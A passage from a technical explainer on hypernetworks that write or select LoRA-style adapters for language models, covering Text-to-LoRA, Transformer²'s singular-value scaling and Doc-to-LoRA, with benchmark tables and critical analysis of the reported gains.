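Ye and Ren first fine-tuned BART on all the training tasks, with each input preceded by its task's description. Then they froze BART and trained the hypernetwork. At each step, the hypernetwork generated adapters from one task's description, BART used them on several examples of that task, and the error was backpropagated through BART to update the hypernetwork. Because the same adapters had to work for all the examples, the hypernetwork had to adapt BART to the task rather than to a single example.

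Ye and Ren tested HYPTER on ZEST, a dataset in which each task is a question asked of many texts. One task is the question "Are mountain bikes allowed at this national park?", asked of twenty paragraphs about different parks. A model masters a task if its answers have an average F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answers, above 90. HYPTER raised the share of new tasks that BART-Large mastered from 3.98% to 4.43%, or fewer than one extra task in 200. The plain BART model also had the description in its input, so this gain is what the adapters added to a prompt. The gain disappeared when they halved the number of training tasks. That makes sense, because a hypernetwork of this kind gets only one description per task to learn from, however many examples the task has.

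*From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) moves to LoRA adapters and adds two sources of training signal. It trains ordinary adapters for known tasks and aligns the hypernetwork's output with them. Before that, it pretrains the hypernetwork on web text. The hypernetwork reads the first part of a passage, the language model reads the second, and the adapted model has to predict the third.

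### Text-to-LoRA step by step

T2L's main target model is Mistral-7B-Instruct. Suppose a user wants this model to solve maths word problems. One description of such a task in the training set begins "This task challenges your problem-solving abilities through mathematical reasoning." An existing text-embedding model, gte-large-en-v1.5, converts the description z into a list of numbers, f(z). Descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.

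The hypernetwork also needs to know which matrix it is writing for. The blogger chanmuzi, in detailed notes on the paper, gives the full input as

φ = [f(z), E[m], E[l]]

where E[m] is a learned list of numbers for the type of matrix (query or value), E[l] is another for the layer, and the brackets join the three lists end to end. A small feedforward network h then computes

(A, B) = h(φ), which gives ΔW = BA.

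Mistral has 32 layers, and T2L changes two matrices in each. Generating one adapter therefore takes 64 inputs, which differ only in E[m] and E[l], and a GPU can process them as one batch. The output has 3.4 million numbers, as does the rank-8 adapter calculated earlier for a model of this shape.

*LatentSkill* (2026), which generates adapters from written skills for AI agents, criticizes T2L for not explicitly modeling how the matrices in different layers interact. T2L computes the change to layer 20 without using the change to layer 19. The two changes can still work together, because both depend on the same description and are evaluated together during training, but h has to learn this coordination indirectly.

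Most of T2L's parameters are in its output layer, as Charakorn and colleagues point out. An output layer needs a weight for every combination of a hidden unit and an output number. With 512 hidden units, for example, writing both A and B for one query matrix would take 512 × 65,536 weights, or about 34 million. Writing one row of A would take only 512 × 4,096, or about 2 million. Charakorn and colleagues therefore built three versions, which write the adapter in pieces of different sizes:

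| Version | Parameters | What each input produces | Inputs for a rank-8 adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 55 million | A and B for one matrix | 64 |
| M | 34 million | either A or B | 128 |
| S | 5 million | one row of A or one column of B | 1,024 |

M needs an extra learned input to specify whether it is writing A or B, and S needs another to specify which row or column. All three still produce the whole adapter in one batched pass. S has fewer parameters than two of the adapters it writes. *Zhyper* (2025) shrinks the output in a different way, by having the hypernetwork produce a compact modulation instead of full LoRA matrices.

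### Copying adapters or training through the target model

Charakorn and colleagues tried two kinds of meta-training. One uses a library of adapters already trained by gradient descent on known tasks. T2L receives each task's description and learns to copy the matching adapter by reducing the absolute differences between the numbers it outputs and the stored ones. The target model isn't needed at this stage.

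Copying existing adapters works well as a way to compress them. Charakorn and colleagues trained T2L to copy nine adapters, each made for one benchmark, and the copies performed as well as the originals. On PIQA and WinoGrande, the copies did better. According to chanmuzi's notes, the originals for those two benchmarks had overfitted and scored below the unadapted model, so an inexact copy may have lost some of the overfitting.

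The other kind of meta-training doesn't require stored adapters. T2L learns from the loss on the frozen target model's answers, as in HYPTER's second stage. Charakorn and colleagues trained T2L this way on 479 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions.

T2L generalises better when it is trained through the target model, averaging 66.3% on unseen benchmarks compared with 61.8% when it is trained by copying, according to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*.

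Copying is difficult because different pairs of LoRA matrices can have the same product. If one training run produces B and A and another produces −B and −A, a network trained to match both pairs may settle halfway between them, where every number is zero and the adapter does nothing. Training through the target model avoids this because the loss depends only on the adapted model's outputs. T2L can then produce whichever pair is easiest to generate from the description.

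The measurements support this explanation. Charakorn and colleagues found almost no correlation between how similar two tasks' descriptions were and how similar their trained adapters' weights were, as chanmuzi reports, so a description is little help in predicting a new task's adapter weights. In *LoRAGen*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared a representative task's adapter with 111 others, using FLAN-T5-large, a smaller model. The similarity of the A and B matrices was almost unrelated to the similarity of the descriptions, but the products BA were more similar when the descriptions were. Much of the trouble therefore seems to come from the LoRA format, and a generator that reproduces the product instead of its two factors ought to do better.

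During training, LoRAGen compares the generated ΔW with the trained one, both in direction and in the strengths of their main components. On six unseen tasks, FLAN-T5-large scored 34.7% by itself, 35.2% with adapters from a T2L that learned by copying, and 40.2% with adapters from LoRAGen. Without the two comparisons of ΔW, LoRAGen scored 36.6%. Huang and colleagues ran their own version of T2L and tested only the copying method, so these results don't show that LoRAGen beats the best version of T2L. The adapter format also can't be the whole problem, because training runs can settle on solutions with different ΔW, and comparing ΔW doesn't fix that.

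### How much does the description contribute?

The most-quoted results for T2L come from two comparisons on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which use different sets of benchmarks. The 479 training tasks did not include these benchmarks. *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the average accuracy in both, in per cent:

| Mistral-7B-Instruct with | Ten benchmarks | Eight benchmarks |
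|---|---|---|
| A plain prompt | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| The description in the prompt | 60.6 | – |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3 | 71.9 |
| An adapter generated by T2L | 67.7 | 73.9 |
| An adapter trained on each benchmark's own task | – | 75.8 |

The eight benchmarks do not include GSM8K (school maths problems) or HumanEval (programming problems). The Decoder rounds T2L's score on the eight to 74.0. The multi-task adapter's 66.3 in the first column and T2L's 66.3 in the comparison with copying are separate results that happen to be equal.

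Generated adapters perform nearly as well as adapters trained on each task. On the eight benchmarks, a separately trained adapter raises the score by 15.8 points over the plain prompt, and a generated one raises it by 13.9 points without any examples of the task. On the ten benchmarks, generated adapters score 7.1 points higher than putting the description in the prompt.

The multi-task adapter is the stronger baseline. Like T2L, it needs no examples of a new task, and it also needs no description or hypernetwork. It scores 10.5 points above the plain prompt on the ten benchmarks, compared with 11.9 for T2L. So weights that are the same for every task provide nearly nine-tenths of T2L's gain. Training on many tasks with instructions probably teaches Mistral general habits that help on most benchmarks, such as giving an answer in the expected form.

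T2L's advantage over the multi-task adapter seems to come from the eight benchmarks other than GSM8K and HumanEval. If both columns come from the same runs, subtracting the eight-benchmark total from the ten-benchmark total gives the combined score on those two. The generated adapters averaged about 42.9% on them, and the multi-task adapter about 43.9%. Rounding could account for most of that one-point difference, but the generated adapters don't appear to have any advantage on these two benchmarks.

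The LoRAGen paper also shows how well a shared adapter can perform. On seven tasks the generators had seen in training, Huang and colleagues' version of T2L scored 88.7% on average, while a shared adapter made by averaging the weights of trained adapters scored 95.8%. Adapters trained on each task reached 96.2%. T2L again learned by copying, but a method that ignores the task description should not have come so close to adapters trained on each task.

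According to the project's repository, T2L also generated reasonable adapters from random descriptions, even when it had been trained through the target model. This is a second result that points to a large general component shared by all of T2L's adapters. An input that matches no known task probably leaves that component mostly intact. This may be useful in practice, since a badly worded request will not necessarily ruin the model, but it also means that a working adapter is poor evidence that T2L identified the task.

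The description has some effect. When Charakorn and colleagues gave T2L descriptions that didn't match the benchmark, scores fell. Adapters for related tasks, such as the programming benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval, also tend to have similar effects on the model's activations. In one example, Mistral got a problem about counting sheep wrong, both without an adapter and with one generated from a vague description. With an adapter generated from either of two relevant descriptions, one about mathematical reasoning and one about programming skill, it got the answer right, but it solved the problem differently in each case. This is only one problem, but it illustrates how changing the description can change the model's approach, which a single shared adapter doesn't allow.

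The advantage over the multi-task adapter is small but probably real. Chanmuzi reports similar patterns on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The advantage might also grow with more training tasks. T2L's scores on new benchmarks generally rose as Charakorn and colleagues increased the number of tasks and the training compute. The S model, however, did slightly worse at 479 tasks, perhaps because 5 million parameters were too few.

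### Adapters from the question alone

Writing a task description is extra work for the user, and the description may be vague or wrong. The question itself contains information about the task. A request to integrate a function, for example, is recognisable as mathematics without a label. In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, Khan, Ramji and colleagues modified T2L so that the hypernetwork reads only the question. *MoEGen* also generates an adapter for each input, but Khan and colleagues introduced a hypernetwork that can predict a range of plausible adapters and sample several.

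The frozen target model first processes the question. The hypernetwork then takes the final layer's activations for every token, rather than a single summary of the text. For each matrix, it uses attention to select the relevant parts of the question. The result passes through a stack of eight feedforward blocks, and separate output layers produce A and B.

In the version that predicts a range, the hypernetwork outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every number in A and B. For a question x, it samples an adapter as

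A = μ_A(x) + σ_A(x) ⊙ ε_A

B = μ_B(x) + σ_B(x) ⊙ ε_B

where each entry of ε is an independent random draw from a normal distribution, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Setting the random draws to zero gives the mean adapter, which the target model can use if there is time for only one answer.

This treats all the numbers as varying independently, which is a simplification. But a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B has 5.5 million numbers, and describing how each pair varies together would take about 15 trillion more. Khan and colleagues tried simpler approximations to that full description and found no benefit.

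The choice of loss turns out to matter more. During training, the hypernetwork samples K adapters for each question, and the target model's loss on the correct answer is measurable for each. Minimising the average loss would push σ towards zero, because most random changes to a good adapter make it worse. All the samples would then be nearly identical, and sampling would be pointless. Khan and colleagues instead use only the best sample:

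loss = min over k of −log p_θ+ΔWₖ(y | x)

Here y is the correct answer. One good adapter among the K is enough for a low loss, so the others can explore.

Another version mixes adapters from a stored bank of 50, each of rank 8. Its hypernetwork predicts a range of mixing coefficients instead of a range for every weight. The coefficients are positive and add up to one. As in WebMix, the update can only combine adapters already in the bank, which keeps the samples near weights known to work. The combined update can have a rank of up to 400.

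Khan and colleagues trained on about 1.3 million examples from mathematics, coding, science and medicine. The next table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in per cent. For "single", the hypernetwork was trained to predict one adapter. For "mean", it was trained to predict a range and then used the mean.

| Method | Gemma3 1B | Llama3.2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
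| Full fine-tuning | 22.4 | 34.0 | 45.4 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| One ordinary LoRA adapter | 18.7 | 25.2 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 60.6 |
| Router picks a stored adapter | 21.0 | 22.6 | 42.2 | 44.1 | 60.6 |
| Generated adapter, single | 17.7 | 23.3 | 41.3 | 47.4 | 61.4 |
| Generated adapter, mean | 21.1 | 27.1 | 48.4 | 50.5 | 61.5 |
| Mixed adapter, single | 19.5 | 36.3 | 50.1 | 56.6 | 67.1 |
| Mixed adapter, mean | 31.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 56.0 | 65.3 |

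A hypernetwork trained to predict a single adapter did worse than one ordinary adapter on three of the five models. When it predicted a range of adapters instead, the mean adapter beat the ordinary one on all five, by 0.9 to 3.8 points. Khan and colleagues think the random variation acts as regularisation, because the mean has to be in a region where nearby weights also work, which makes it less fragile. But the benefit is smaller or absent on the larger models, and the mixing version did slightly worse with a range on both Llama3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B.

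The mixing version scores best, but it also had more training. Its bank trained for three epochs, or passes through the data, before the hypernetwork trained for one more, while the version that writes A and B directly trained for only one. The comparison also leaves out the unadapted models, so it ranks the methods without showing how much any of them helped. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, which makes up much of the training set, so they are an easier test for T2L than a new kind of task would be.

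Sampling gives the target model several attempts at a question. A common way to use extra compute is to keep the weights fixed, sample several answers by choosing tokens with some randomness, and take a majority vote. Khan and colleagues instead sample several adapters, let each adapted model give its most likely answer, and vote on those. These are the results with 32 answers per question, for the three models with full published figures:

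| Method | Gemma3 1B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, random tokens | 38.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 |
| One ordinary LoRA adapter, random tokens | 37.6 | 55.9 | 68.7 |
| One generated adapter, random tokens | 36.8 | 56.7 | 68.3 |
| 32 generated adapters | 37.7 | 59.9 | 66.9 |
| One mixed adapter, random tokens | 35.7 | 63.3 | 72.4 |
| 32 mixed adapters | 41.1 | 61.0 | 71.1 |

Sampling adapters beat sampling tokens from the corresponding single adapter in three of the six comparisons and lost in the other three. Khan and colleagues describe it as competitive and often stronger, which is fair for small numbers of answers but too favorable for 32. On Qwen3 1.7B, for example, the lead of sampled generated adapters shrinks from 9.0 points with one answer to 3.2 points with 32. Varying the weights is a workable way to get different answers, but these results don't show that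 it is clearly better than sampling tokens.

Generating the adapters takes a large hypernetwork. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version that predicts a range has 295 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the target model. Raising the adapter rank to 128 would take 1.7 billion parameters, as many as the target model, even for a single adapter. Sampling more adapters reduces the need for a large hypernetwork. On Qwen3 4B, increasing the hypernetwork from 25 million to a billion parameters raised accuracy by 4.5 points with one sampled adapter, but by only 0.9 points with 64.

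Khan and colleagues also tested whether each question needs its own adapter. They generated adapters from half of a benchmark's questions, averaged them, and used the result for the other half. It remained effective on questions the hypernetwork had never seen, which suggests that much of each adapter depends on the kind of question rather than the particular one. They averaged the A matrices together and the B matrices together, which could have failed badly with separately trained adapters because of the sign problem. A single hypernetwork probably writes similar adapters in a consistent way, so its outputs can be averaged safely.

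The advantage of generating an adapter over using a shared one depends partly on how varied the tasks are. Khan and colleagues trained hypernetworks and shared adapters on between 4 and 512 domains. On unseen domains, a shared adapter did about as well as the hypernetworks when the training set was narrow, but fell behind as the set became more varied. That fits the idea that one set of weights can't suit very different tasks. But T2L trained on 479 tasks and beat the shared adapter by only 1.4 points, so variety in the training tasks doesn't guarantee a large advantage.

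## How does Transformer² adapt a model by rescaling singular values?

Transformer² splits each weight matrix of a language model into fixed components and changes only how strongly each component acts. It stores a few lists of multipliers and picks or mixes them for each task, whereas Text-to-LoRA writes millions of new numbers per task. Sakana AI released Transformer² in January 2025, a few months before Text-to-LoRA. Transformer² slightly improved models from 2024 on most new tasks, but the evidence that it beats LoRA is weak because the main comparison changed both the training objective and the method.

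### Splitting a matrix into components

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a product of three others:

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the layer's input, and the columns of U are directions in its output. Within each of the two matrices, the columns have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. Σ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal, the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, and zeros elsewhere. For an input x, this gives

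Wx = σ₁u₁(v₁·x) + σ₂u₂(v₂·x) + …

Each component measures how much of the input points along vᵢ, multiplies that amount by σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ.

Singular value fine-tuning (SVF) freezes U and V and learns one multiplier zᵢ for each singular value. The weight update is then

ΔW = (z₁ − 1)σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + (z₂ − 1)σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A multiplier of 1 leaves a component unchanged, 0 removes it and 2 doubles it. *Transformer-Squared* (Sun, Cetin and Tang, 2025) presents SVF as a new method, but *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2022 paper by another group.

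A small example shows what the multipliers can and cannot do. Take

W = [2 0; 0 1]

which doubles the first input direction and leaves the second unchanged. U and V are both the identity matrix here, and the singular values are 2 and 1. The multipliers (0.5, 2) give

W' = [1 0; 0 2]

so the layer now favours the second direction. But no multipliers can make the first input direction affect the second output direction, because the two off-diagonal entries stay at zero whatever z is. A rank-1 LoRA update can do this. With B = (−2, 1) as a column and A = (1, 0) as a row, BA = [−2 0; 1 0] and

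W' = [0 0; 1 1]

which sends the input (1, 0) to (0, 1). Rank-1 LoRA, in turn, can't make the change from diag(2, 1) to diag(1, 2), because the difference, diag(−1, 1), has rank 2.

SVF needs few numbers because it uses one multiplier per singular value. In a model like Llama3-8B, each layer's query matrix has 4,096 singular values and its value matrix has 1,024, so adapting both matrices in all 32 layers takes 163,840 multipliers. A rank-8 adapter for the same matrices has 3.4 million numbers, about 20 times as many. Sun and colleagues' fuller version also adapts the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, and has 0.58 million multipliers.

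Sun and colleagues argue that a pretrained model already has most of the abilities a task requires, so fine-tuning only has to make them easier to express. This is plausible, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to do this by rescaling components. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) compared attention matrices before and after both supervised and reinforcement learning fine-tuning. The singular values changed by at most about 0.005, while the singular vectors rotated. SVF instead trains the singular values and freezes the singular vectors.

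### Training the expert vectors

An expert vector is the full set of multipliers for one kind of task. Sun and colleagues trained three for each model, one each on GSM8K (school maths), MBPP-Pro (short programming problems) and ARC-Easy (multiple-choice science questions). All this training happens before the system receives a new task.

The training uses REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. The model writes an answer ŷ to a question x, and a checker gives a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the multipliers to maximise

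the average of r · log p_W'(ŷ | x) − λ KL( p_W' ‖ p_W )

where W' stands for the rescaled weights. The first term makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. The second is a penalty for moving far from the original model's behaviour. Sun and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 0.3 and kept the one that did best on validation data.

This objective needs only a way to check the final answer, so the dataset doesn't have to include worked solutions. But if the model almost never solves a problem, there is little to reinforce, which Sun and colleagues list as a limitation.

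### Two passes at inference

Transformer² uses a first pass to determine which multipliers to use and a second pass to answer the prompt with the rescaled weights. It can choose the multipliers in three ways.

The simplest way to choose an expert vector is to use a fixed prompt that tells the model to sort the question into a category such as maths or code, or into "others". Transformer² then loads the vector for that category, or keeps the original weights if the category is "others".

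A second method trains another expert vector to improve the sorting. The system loads this classification expert for the first pass, then replaces it with the chosen task vector for the second.

The third method, few-shot adaptation, mixes the expert vectors instead of choosing one:

z' = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃

This method requires a few examples of the new task with known answers. Sun and colleagues used ten. The cross-entropy method finds the coefficients α by drawing many random sets from a normal distribution and running the model on the ten examples with each set. It keeps the sets that score best, fits a new normal distribution to them, and repeats the process up to 100 times. Ten examples allow only eleven scores, so ties are likely. The search breaks them by choosing the set with which the model gives the highest probability to the correct answers it produced. The search runs only once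 per task, and every prompt can then use the same mixture.

Because U and V are fixed, mixing the vectors is the same as mixing the adapted matrices. If the coefficients add up to one, the result is α₁ΔW₁ + α₂ΔW₂ + α₃ΔW₃, a weighted sum like WebMix's. Sun and colleagues count this as an advantage over LoRA, but LoRA adapters can also be combined if the products BA are mixed instead of B and A separately.

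### Results on new tasks

Sun and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks that none of the experts had trained on: MATH (competition problems), HumanEval and ARC-Challenge (a harder set of science questions). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and method | MATH | HumanEval | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, unchanged | 24.54 | 60.98 | 80.63 |
| Best LoRA adapter | 24.12 | 52.44 | 81.06 |
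| Classification by prompt | 25.22 | 61.59 | 81.74 |
| Classification expert | 25.18 | 62.80 | 81.37 |
| Few-shot mixture | 25.47 | 62.99 | 82.61 |
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 13.02 | 43.29 | 71.76 |
| Best LoRA adapter | 13.16 | 37.80 | 75.77 |
| Classification by prompt | 11.86 | 43.90 | 72.35 |
| Classification expert | 11.60 | 43.90 | 74.83 |
| Few-shot mixture | 13.39 | 47.40 | 75.47 |
| Llama3-70B, unchanged | 40.64 | 78.66 | 87.63 |
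| Best LoRA adapter | 25.40 | 73.78 | 83.70 |
| Classification by prompt | 40.44 | 79.88 | 88.48 |

Llama3-8B improved slightly on every benchmark with every method. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the unchanged model solved 100 (60.98%), and it solved 101 and 103 with the two classification methods. The few-shot score matches 97 of the 154 problems left after setting ten aside. The unchanged model would solve about 94 of those if its successes were evenly spread, and a gain of three problems could easily be chance. Mistral gained more from the few-shot mixture, about four points on both HumanEval and ARC-Challenge.

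The few-shot scores may also be slightly too high. Sun and colleagues ran the search in several configurations, such as one set of coefficients for the whole model or a separate set for each layer. They had no validation data for choosing between these configurations, and reported the best score. They did much the same for LoRA, though, reporting its best score on each benchmark from any of the trained adapters.

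Both classification methods made Mistral worse at MATH. The classification expert sorted questions more accurately than the prompt did, yet it scored lower on MATH for both Mistral and Llama3-8B. The vector with the matching label doesn't seem to be the most useful one. In both models, the few-shot search for MATH gave the GSM8K vector the smallest of the three coefficients. Sun and colleagues suggest that competition problems depend more on logical reasoning than on school arithmetic. An equal mixture didn't help either, scoring 24.47% on Llama3-8B, just below the unchanged model.

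The first pass is fairly quick with the prompt method because the model only has to write a category name. It took 13% as long as the second pass on MATH, 19% on HumanEval and 47% on ARC-Challenge, where the answers are also short. The few-shot search takes much longer. A light version, with three examples and ten rounds, took about 11 minutes on ARC-Challenge and scored 82.08%, while the second pass of the prompt method took 28.5 seconds for the whole benchmark. The search is worthwhile if many prompts share a task, but not for a single question.

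Sun and colleagues also applied Llama3-8B's expert vectors to Mistral. HumanEval rose from 43.29% to 45.12% and ARC-Challenge from 71.76% to 72.01%, while MATH fell from 13.02% to 11.96%. Shuffling the multipliers lowered all three scores below the unchanged model's, so their order matters. But there is no obvious reason why two separately trained models would store the same skill in, say, their 50th component. The vectors may instead carry over a broad pattern, such as strengthening large components relative to small ones. This makes it hard to accept the claim in *Transformer²*, Sakana AI's summary for general readers, that the components are separate pieces for maths or language understanding.

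### Does it beat LoRA?

On the three tasks used for training, SVF scored higher than LoRA in six of nine comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in two. On GSM8K, for example, SVF raised Llama3-8B's score from 75.89% to 79.15%, while LoRA raised it to 77.18%. But SVF's expert vectors were trained with reinforcement learning, while the LoRA adapters were trained with next-token prediction on official solutions. Sakana AI attributes the gains to the training objective.

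An ablation on Llama3-8B varied the method and the objective separately. These are the GSM8K scores when only the attention layers change:

| Method | Policy gradient | Next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| SVF | 76.19 | 60.50 |
| LoRA | 57.92 | 77.18 |

In the ablation, SVF works with policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes REINFORCE, but fails badly with next-token prediction, while the reverse is true of LoRA. Without the feedforward layers, LoRA's better score is a point higher than SVF's. When those layers are also trained, SVF reaches 79.23%, while LoRA with next-token prediction falls to 75.66%. The ablation doesn't test LoRA on the feedforward layers with policy gradient, although later work suggests LoRA would do best in that setting.

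Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in policy-gradient training, even at rank 1. The experiments used GSM8K and MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model in the ablation. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than those on the feedforward layers. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also describes LoRA as surprisingly competitive for reinforcement learning. So LoRA's score of 57.92% is weak evidence of how well it works in general.

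Sun and colleagues blame instability for the failure of that run, and report that training collapsed at every learning rate they tried, from 0.0002 to 0.05. That range may have been too high. Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *ESSA*, trained LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a newer policy gradient method, and reached 84.7% on GSM8K at a learning rate of 0.0001. GRPO and the Thinking Machines experiments also subtract the average reward of several answers to the same question, which makes the training signal less noisy, while Sun and colleagues' objective uses the raw reward.

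Some of the instability may still be real. *Structure Over Scale*, a 2026 conference paper, found that at moderate batch sizes, LoRA can collapse irrecoverably under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, once its rank passes a threshold. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) compared more than twelve methods and found that variants such as DoRA and AdaLoRA consistently beat standard LoRA.

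SVF did poorly with next-token prediction partly because a very small update can't hold all the details of the text a model is trained to imitate. The model has to fit every token of a solution, including incidental wording. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, so a very small update can hold what the model learns from it. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers, which control changes built from the SVD of the model's weight matrices. Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, but only to 83% with supervised training. The effect was weaker in Llama models, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

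The training text is a more likely cause than limited capacity of SVF's fall to 15 points below the unchanged model. GSM8K's official solutions are terse, and a model that learns to imitate them may stop writing out the longer working it relies on. Limited capacity can't explain the fall, because supervised training still helped a little with only 13 trainable numbers, and SVF had 160,000. In *SVFT* (2024), the plain version of a related method trained only the singular values, about 0.2 million of them, with supervised learning on maths questions. It scored up to 18% higher, in relative terms, than methods with six times as many trainable parameters, including rank-1 LoRA.

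The same thing may have happened to the LoRA baseline on Llama3-70B. LoRA training lowered the model's scores from 85.29% to 77.26% on GSM8K, from 80.81% to 68.69% on MBPP-Pro, and from 40.64% to 25.40% on MATH. Sun and colleagues point to the small training sets and their lack of detailed reasoning. The schedule may also have encouraged overfitting. Training was set to 200 steps of 256 examples each, so a full run would go through the coding set, which has only hundreds of examples, more than 50 times. With these scores, the original model would be a better choice than the LoRA adapter. On MATH, Transformer² with Llama3-70B beats LoRA by 15 points but scores 0.2 points below the original model.

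In the most recent direct comparison of SVF and LoRA, Wang and colleagues used the same supervised objective for both methods and adapted the same pretrained model separately to each of eight tasks. SVF preserved the model's GSM8K ability more consistently than LoRA did, but it learned the new tasks less well. This result would be expected if SVF's fixed directions protect old abilities but also restrict new ones. Wang and colleagues' own method trains all the singular values and, in selected components, the singular vectors too.

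In ESSA, Korotyshova and colleagues first give the model a LoRA adapter through brief supervised training, then adjust only the singular values of the adapter's matrices B and A, about 1,800 numbers in a typical case. An evolutionary search broadly similar to the cross-entropy method reached 72.3% on the MATH500 benchmark. GRPO on the same kind of singular values reached between 32% and 51%, even with the best of nine learning rates. Sun and colleagues credit SVF with making reinforcement learning stable, but here gradient-based reinforcement learning did badly on singular values. The two cases differ, since SVF rescales the model's own matrices and has far more multipliers. When Korotyshova and colleagues replaced the adapter's singular vectors with random directions, the GSM8K score fell only from 83.8% to 82.3%, so in that setting the small size of the search space mattered more than which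 directions it contained.

### Selecting a vector or writing weights?

Transformer² changes the target model's weights between the two passes without using gradient descent at that point. Whether this counts as direct weight writing depends on where the update comes from. In the two classification methods, the network only picks a category. With three experts and an "others" option, it chooses among four possible updates, one of which leaves the weights unchanged. This is even less control than WebMix's router has, so the classification methods are closer to a mixture-of-experts router, except that they choose once per prompt instead of once per token.

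The few-shot method can produce updates beyond the stored ones, but no trained network outputs them. A search algorithm finds the coefficients by testing candidates on examples with known answers. This makes the method closer to a data-mediated update, though it uses a gradient-free search over a handful of numbers instead of gradient descent over millions. It also scores best on both smaller models, so the strongest results for Transformer² come from fitting to examples of the task, which Text-to-LoRA does not need.

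## Can a document be written into a model's weights in one pass?

A hypernetwork can write much of a document into a model's weights in one pass, and the model can then answer questions about it without the text in its prompt. Its answers are usually less accurate than they would be with the text, but how much less varies a lot. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026, keeps about 82% of the accuracy the model has with the text in its prompt on short Wikipedia passages, but only about half on research papers.

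An adapter for a document has to store new facts, unlike most adapters for tasks. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* presents the method as a step towards the durable factual memory found in biological systems.

### From activations to an adapter

The main target model is Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with 26 layers. It processes the document once with its weights frozen, which produces a list of activations for every token at every layer. The hypernetwork uses the activations that enter each layer to write that layer's update.

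The hypernetwork has eight learned queries, one for each unit of rank. Each query attends to all the document's tokens and collects a weighted mix of their activations. After eight rounds of this, an output head specific to the layer turns each query's result into one row of A and one column of B. Writing aᵢ for the rows and bᵢ for the columns, the update does this to a layer's input x:

ΔWx = α(b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + b₈(a₈·x))

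Each pair works like a key and a value in a fast weight matrix. The model has 26 layers, so a document gets 208 pairs, though a single fact may well be spread over several of them. Charakorn and colleagues change only one matrix per layer, the "down projection" at the end of the feedforward block, so the adapter has about 2.4 million numbers.

Attention accepts any number of tokens, but eight queries always produce eight pairs. To give longer documents more room, Doc-to-LoRA cuts them into chunks of up to 8,000 tokens and writes an adapter for each chunk. It then stacks the A matrices on top of each other and puts the B matrices side by side. For n chunks, the product is

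BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₙAₙ

with rank up to 8n. Joining the adapters is therefore the same as adding their updates.

This has some drawbacks. The hypernetwork processes each chunk separately, so if Dr Okafor is named in one chunk and appears only as "she" in the next, the second adapter can't link "she" to the name. Because the adapters are added together, swapping two chunks leaves the weights unchanged. The rank also grows only in steps of 8,000 tokens, so a one-page memo and a 7,000-token report get adapters of the same size. For separate documents, *Latent Merger* (2026) trains a small network to combine them before the hypernetwork produces any weights.

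### Imitating a model that has the text

Meta-training looks for hypernetwork weights φ that minimise

the average over documents c, and over (x, y) in D_c, of KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ+H_φ(c)(y | x) ).

This is the context distillation loss, except that the adapter comes from the hypernetwork instead of gradient descent.

Matching the whole distribution gives the adapted model more information per token than training on the correct answer alone. Suppose that, with the text in its context, the model gives 70% to "Paris" as the next word and 25% to "Versailles". Ordinary next-token prediction would train the adapted model on just one of them. The KL loss also trains it to treat the other as a reasonable candidate and almost everything else as unlikely. And because the target model generated the answers itself, the adapter doesn't have to change how the model writes. In practice, Charakorn and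 colleagues store only the 16 highest-scoring candidates for each token.

The comparison of losses used hypernetworks that were halfway through training. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the KL version reached 81.9% of the score from reading the passage, and the next-token version reached 76.3%. The gap was wider on a more unusual task, in which the hypernetwork received the question and the target model had only the passage in its prompt. On this task, the KL version recovered 38.5% of the words in the correct answers, and the next-token version recovered 23.5%. The KL version's figure rose to 58.7% after full training, although the hypernetwork had trained only on documents. However, the answers were very wordy.

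The training data consists of about 3.2 million texts, mostly educational web pages. A larger Gemma model wrote ten questions for each web page. Charakorn and colleagues list 20 million texts with five question–answer pairs each in their conference slides, so they may have trained a larger version later. Training was unstable when the hypernetwork had to write several adapters per document from the start, so it trained on single chunks for the first 80,000 steps and on documents split into one to eight chunks for the last 20,000. The run took about five days on eight H200 GPUs, and each new target model needs a separate run.

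### One number in 40,000 tokens

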